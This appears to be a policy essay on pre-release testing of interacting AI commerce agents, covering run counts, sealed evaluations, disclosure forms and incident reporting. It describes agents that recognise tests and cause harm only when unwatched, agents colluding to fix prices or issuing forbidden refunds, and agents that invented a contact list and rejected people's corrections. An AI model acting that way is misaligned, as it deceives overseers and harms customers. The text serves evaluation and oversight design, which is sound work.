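| Conflicting incentives | A rival proposes a minimum price; a supplier cites a false quote; a customer's agent requests a forbidden refund |
| Shared environment | Two agents book scarce trucks; two agents edit the same file; a seller asks to continue on an outside channel |

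The missing file comes from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took this as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

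None of these mechanisms has the record of predicting harm that liver enzymes have, so an agent that passes all 12 scenarios might still fail in a similar-looking scenario outside the set. Testers could check the selection each year by seeing whether agents that did badly in a scenario also had more real incidents of that type. They could replace scenarios whose results didn't predict incidents with replays of real ones.

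### A test plan with 28,800 runs

Suppose a developer tests a new shopping agent against eight panel agents in 12 scenarios. That gives 96 cells, each pairing one panel agent with one scenario. At 300 runs per cell, the test takes 28,800 runs.

If a cell has no harm in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit for its harm rate is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean runs only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). An agent with this clean result that handled a million refund requests a year could still make up to about 10,000 bad refunds.

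The limit is also too low if the runs are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 versions of a refund dispute and runs each one ten times. If the ten runs of each version always end the same way, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

With 96 cells, some will look dangerous by chance. Suppose the tester checks whether each cell's harm rate is above 1% and accepts up to a 5% risk of a false alarm in each cell. If every cell's true rate is exactly 1%, a 5% risk would produce about five false alarms (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). The expected number is closer to three, because harmful runs come in whole numbers and the lowest cut-off that keeps the risk under 5% is seven harmful runs in 300.

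A stricter cut-off would remove most false alarms but also miss more real problems. The better option is to give every flagged cell another 300 runs and fail it only if it reaches seven again:

| Rule for failing a cell | Chance of any false failure among 96 cells | Chance of catching a cell with a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven harmful runs in 300 | 96% | 80% |
| Eleven harmful runs in 300 | 3% | 29% |
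| Seven in 300, then seven in another 300 | 10% | 64% |

The repeat runs for three false alarms add only 900 runs to the total. Measuring the interaction effect takes another 3,600 runs of the new agent with its own copies. The host needs to run each panel agent with its own copies only once and can reuse the results for every new agent.

The host would also need to grade the outcomes automatically, often with another language model, because reading 28,800 runs at two minutes each would take 960 hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) recommends such grading for its scale and consistency but warns of its limitations. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of clean runs as harmful, a perfectly safe agent would appear to have a harm rate of 1%. People should therefore read every run the grader flags, which would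 take about ten hours for a safe agent at that error rate. They should also read a random sample of the other runs.

### Short tests and simulated years

A simulated year between GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena costs about $580, with each agent sending 3,000 to 6,000 messages. At the same price per message, a refund dispute in which each agent sends ten messages costs $1 to $2. Other models would cost more or less, but the difference between short and long tests would remain large:

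| Test | Runs | Approximate cost | 95% upper limit if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test of all 96 cells | 28,800 | $28,000 to $56,000 | 1% in each cell |
| Simulated years, 30 with each panel agent | 240 | $139,000 | 9.5% with each panel agent |
| Simulated years in place of every short run | 28,800 | $16.7 million | 1% in each cell |

A large developer could afford the short test and the 240 long games. The long games are worth including because some schemes take time to develop and an agent that rarely lies has many more chances to lie in a year. Thirty games with each panel agent would reveal frequent collusion but could easily miss a scheme that appears in one game in 50.

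The panel covers only eight counterparties, but group tests can widen the coverage at little cost. If 21 products are on the market, five groups, each with the new agent and four others, cover all 20 other products, and 30 short runs of each group cost less than $1,000 in total. Because one agent in a group can hide a problem between two others, a good group result should never override a pair's failure in the panel test. A bad group result is a good reason to test those agents separately.

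### Testing an agent without handing over the model

Both sides of an outside test have something to hide, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains. The developer wants to protect its model's weights, and the tester wants to protect the questions. In an interaction test, the tester also has to protect the secret panel members. There are three ways to arrange this:

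| Method | Where the model runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | On the developer's servers | The developer could read the test messages or change the model |
| Secure hardware | In a sealed part of a computer, called an enclave | Everyone has to trust the hardware and whoever can touch it |
| Independent host with its own copy | On the host's servers | A thief could steal the weights from the host |

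Remote access is the easiest method and good enough for most of the public panel. Google DeepMind (2026) says contracts and a promise not to log messages have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. A secret panel needs stronger protection, because a developer that recorded even a few runs could use them to train its next model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains how a sealed test works. The enclave first proves which software it is running, using a signature from its chip. The developer then sends it an encrypted model, and the tester sends an encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and publishes the score along with hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's material. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave too, those customers can check that they are using the model that was tested.

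Google DeepMind and several partners ran a double-blind test of a commercial model in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so neither risked exposing real secrets.

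These tests question a single model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the Gemini tests, describes prompts designed to draw out harmful content. For an interaction test, the host would have to load two companies' agents and pass messages between them. It would also have to simulate the shops, payments and websites inside the sealed system, because any outside connection could leak information. The design by Schnabl and colleagues releases only an overall score, which would not help a developer find out why its agent failed. The host could also release each agent's own messages from the failed runs.

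Sealed tests can be slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, excluding the enclave. At their prices, the sealed test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, the 60 million tokens of a simulated year in the vending test would take 377 days.

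They expect suitable graphics chips to cut the extra cost to about five times. The short test would then cost $140,000 to $280,000 and the 240 simulated years about $700,000. To save money, the host could seal only the runs with secret panel members.

Secure hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to the computer places a device between the processor and its memory and extracts the keys. The attacker can then run an AI model without protection while the system still appears secure. The Gemini tests ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google with the machines. An interaction test would be safer on computers that belong to none of the companies involved.

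An independent host would be very powerful, especially if it were the only one and the companies it tested funded it. It could favour a large customer or fall behind technically. Instead, several hosts could follow the same public rules, and each could repeat a random 5% of another's cells. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards, which could help hosts run comparable tests.

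Britain will soon have a large shared environment for agents, built as a competition. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a government research programme with nearly £50 million, is building the arena with Andon Labs and two other partners. From early 2027, agents there will run small businesses, trade and sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) says anyone in the world will be able to take part. A future host could learn a lot from the arena, but it is a poor place to first test an unreleased agent because it involves real customers.

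### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the whole plan. Suppose it recognises 80% of the runs and causes no harm in them, but causes harm in 5% of the rest. In 300 runs, it would cause harm about three times, well below the cut-off of seven. Its apparent harm rate would be 1%, but its rate with real customers would be 5%.

Gradient Institute concludes that testing can prove that an agent has a capability but cannot rule one out if the agent has a reason to hide it. Among other remedies, it suggests a honeypot test, in which testers tell agents that nobody is monitoring them and check whether their behaviour changes. This works only if the agents believe they are unmonitored.

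The host could also read the agent's reasoning and exclude the runs in which it mentions a test. In the example, this would leave 60 runs, three of them harmful. The resulting rate of 5% is correct, but from so few runs the host could only estimate that the true rate is between 1% and 14%. The method fails if the agent recognises a test without writing that down, which could become more likely if developers penalised agents during training for mentioning tests.

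The best check is therefore a limited release. The agent could start with low spending limits and a small share of customers while the developer compares its real harm rate with the test result. If the real rate is several times higher, the test is a poor guide to that agent, and the limits should stay in place.

### A one-page interaction disclosure

The host and the developer would publish a short form before release. Here is one with invented entries:

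| Item | Example | Can they publish it without trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | ShopAgent 4.2, with a hash of the model, instructions and tools | Yes |
| What it may do | Spend up to $500 per order; cannot issue refunds | Yes |
| Panel and test dates | Panel 2027-A, five public and three secret members; 3–12 March | Yes |
| Scenarios and definition of harm | The 12 standard scenarios | Yes, except for any the host keeps secret |
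| Overall result | 61 harmful runs in 28,800 | Yes |
| Worst three cells | Forbidden refunds with agent C: 14 in 300, then 12 in 300 | Yes |
| Own-copy rates and baseline | 0.2% for this agent and 0.3% for agent C; additive baseline | Yes |
| How the host judged harm | Automatic grader; people checked every flagged run | Yes |
| Signs that the agent recognised a test | 11% of runs | Yes, but not always the reasoning behind the figure |
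| Who ran the test and what they could not see | Independent host; no access to the weights | Yes |
| Faults and fixes | Refund fault reduced but not removed | Yes, but not always the technical details |
| Limits on use | A person must approve refunds involving agent C | Yes |

The form omits the weights, training data and full instructions, and a reader doesn't need them to understand the result. A separate file would list the other 93 cells, with the raw number of runs and harmful outcomes for each.

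Readers could mistake a clean result for proof of safety. To discourage this, the form should give the upper limit on the true rate next to the number of harmful runs observed, for example "0 harmful runs in 300, so the true rate could be up to 1%". It should also state that the result applies only to the settings tested.

A bigger problem is that the form names another company's agent, which may not be at fault. In the example, agent C could be making forged refund requests, or ShopAgent could be unusually easy to fool. The host should give C's developer the result before publishing it, and should publish the developer's reply. The host could also show how C did with every other agent the host had tested, so that readers could see whether the problem was specific to this pair.

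### Updates, altered agents and open-weight models

A developer that released models as often as Anthropic released Claude Opus models in 2026, about one every 53 days, would need seven full tests a year. These would cost up to $1.4 million, including the simulated years but not sealing. Each new model should get a full test. After a smaller change, the developer could rerun only the 12 worst cells and 12 others chosen at random, which takes 7,200 runs. If these results were clearly worse, it would have to run the remaining cells.

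An agent can also become less safe when only its surroundings change. Gradient Institute gives the example of a booking agent that passes a test with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it may be competing for scarce places with dozens of agents that have learned new strategies. The institute recommends updating the test environment regularly and comparing the agent's results with its earlier ones. The host could do both by changing only two or three panel members at a time. If an unchanged agent did worse with the new members but the same with the old ones, the change in the panel would be the likely cause.

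Deployers also change the agents they buy. A shop that kept the tested instructions and tools, changing only details such as its name and opening hours, could use the seller's result. Otherwise, it could run a smaller test, which would be much weaker than the full one but far better than none. It would run three relevant scenarios 30 times with each of the eight panel agents. These 720 runs would cost about $700 to $1,400. If none caused harm, the average harm rate would probably be below 0.4%, but the upper limit for any single scenario with any single agent would still be 9.5%.

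An open-weight model may have nobody to sponsor its test because the developer is abroad, has no interest in the regime or has closed down. The host could download the model and test it without needing permission, using a standard set of instructions, and marketplaces could share the cost because their customers would benefit. Open-weight models would also be convenient to include in the panel because the host can keep an exact copy for years, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a model that runs on its own servers.

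The test result would apply only to the original weights. Retraining the model would change its hash, so a marketplace could treat the new version as untested. But the marketplace can check the hash only if the agent runs on secure hardware or someone trustworthy inspects it. Otherwise, a deployer could claim to run the tested model while running another.

### Incident reports and consequences

Testing before release has to be linked to reports from real use. Each report should name both agents and their versions, and each deployer should also submit the number of encounters between each pair of agents. These counts don't need to include customer data. Companies may object that the counts would reveal how much they sell, so the host could collect them in confidence and publish only harm rates, or broad ranges for the number of encounters.

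The counts depend on identifying each agent. For shared markets, Gradient Institute proposes a common identity system and records that each company signs, so that nobody can alter them without detection. Agents on the open web often have no reliable identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A harm rate per agent would mean little there, because one person can add thousands of agents at almost no cost.

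If a cell failed twice, the developer could fix the agent and retest it, or release it with a restriction that prevented the harm. For example, a marketplace could require a person to approve refunds between those two agents. If the harm occurred with most of the panel, the marketplace should refuse the agent until the developer fixed it. This would be a small extra step in a market that already requires certificates from its members, as trading venues do.

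Severe penalties for failing the test could encourage companies to train their agents for it or avoid finding faults. Penalties should be heaviest for hiding a result, submitting a different agent from the one on sale, or ignoring a confirmed fault. A company should face no penalty for a fault it published and fixed before release.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two agents cause harm together. If two agents fix prices, both took part, so both should be restricted even if only one proposed it. Gradient Institute describes a marketplace in which members must withdraw agents whose reasoning reveals collusion, and the operator automatically suspends agents whose prices rise together. Sellers may also raise prices together because their costs have gone up, so some suspensions would be mistaken, and members should be able to appeal quickly.

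Gradient Institute advises companies to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile on the open web, where no operator controls entry. A shop can do this without knowing anything about the other agent, by limiting what its own agent may pay, promise or disclose.
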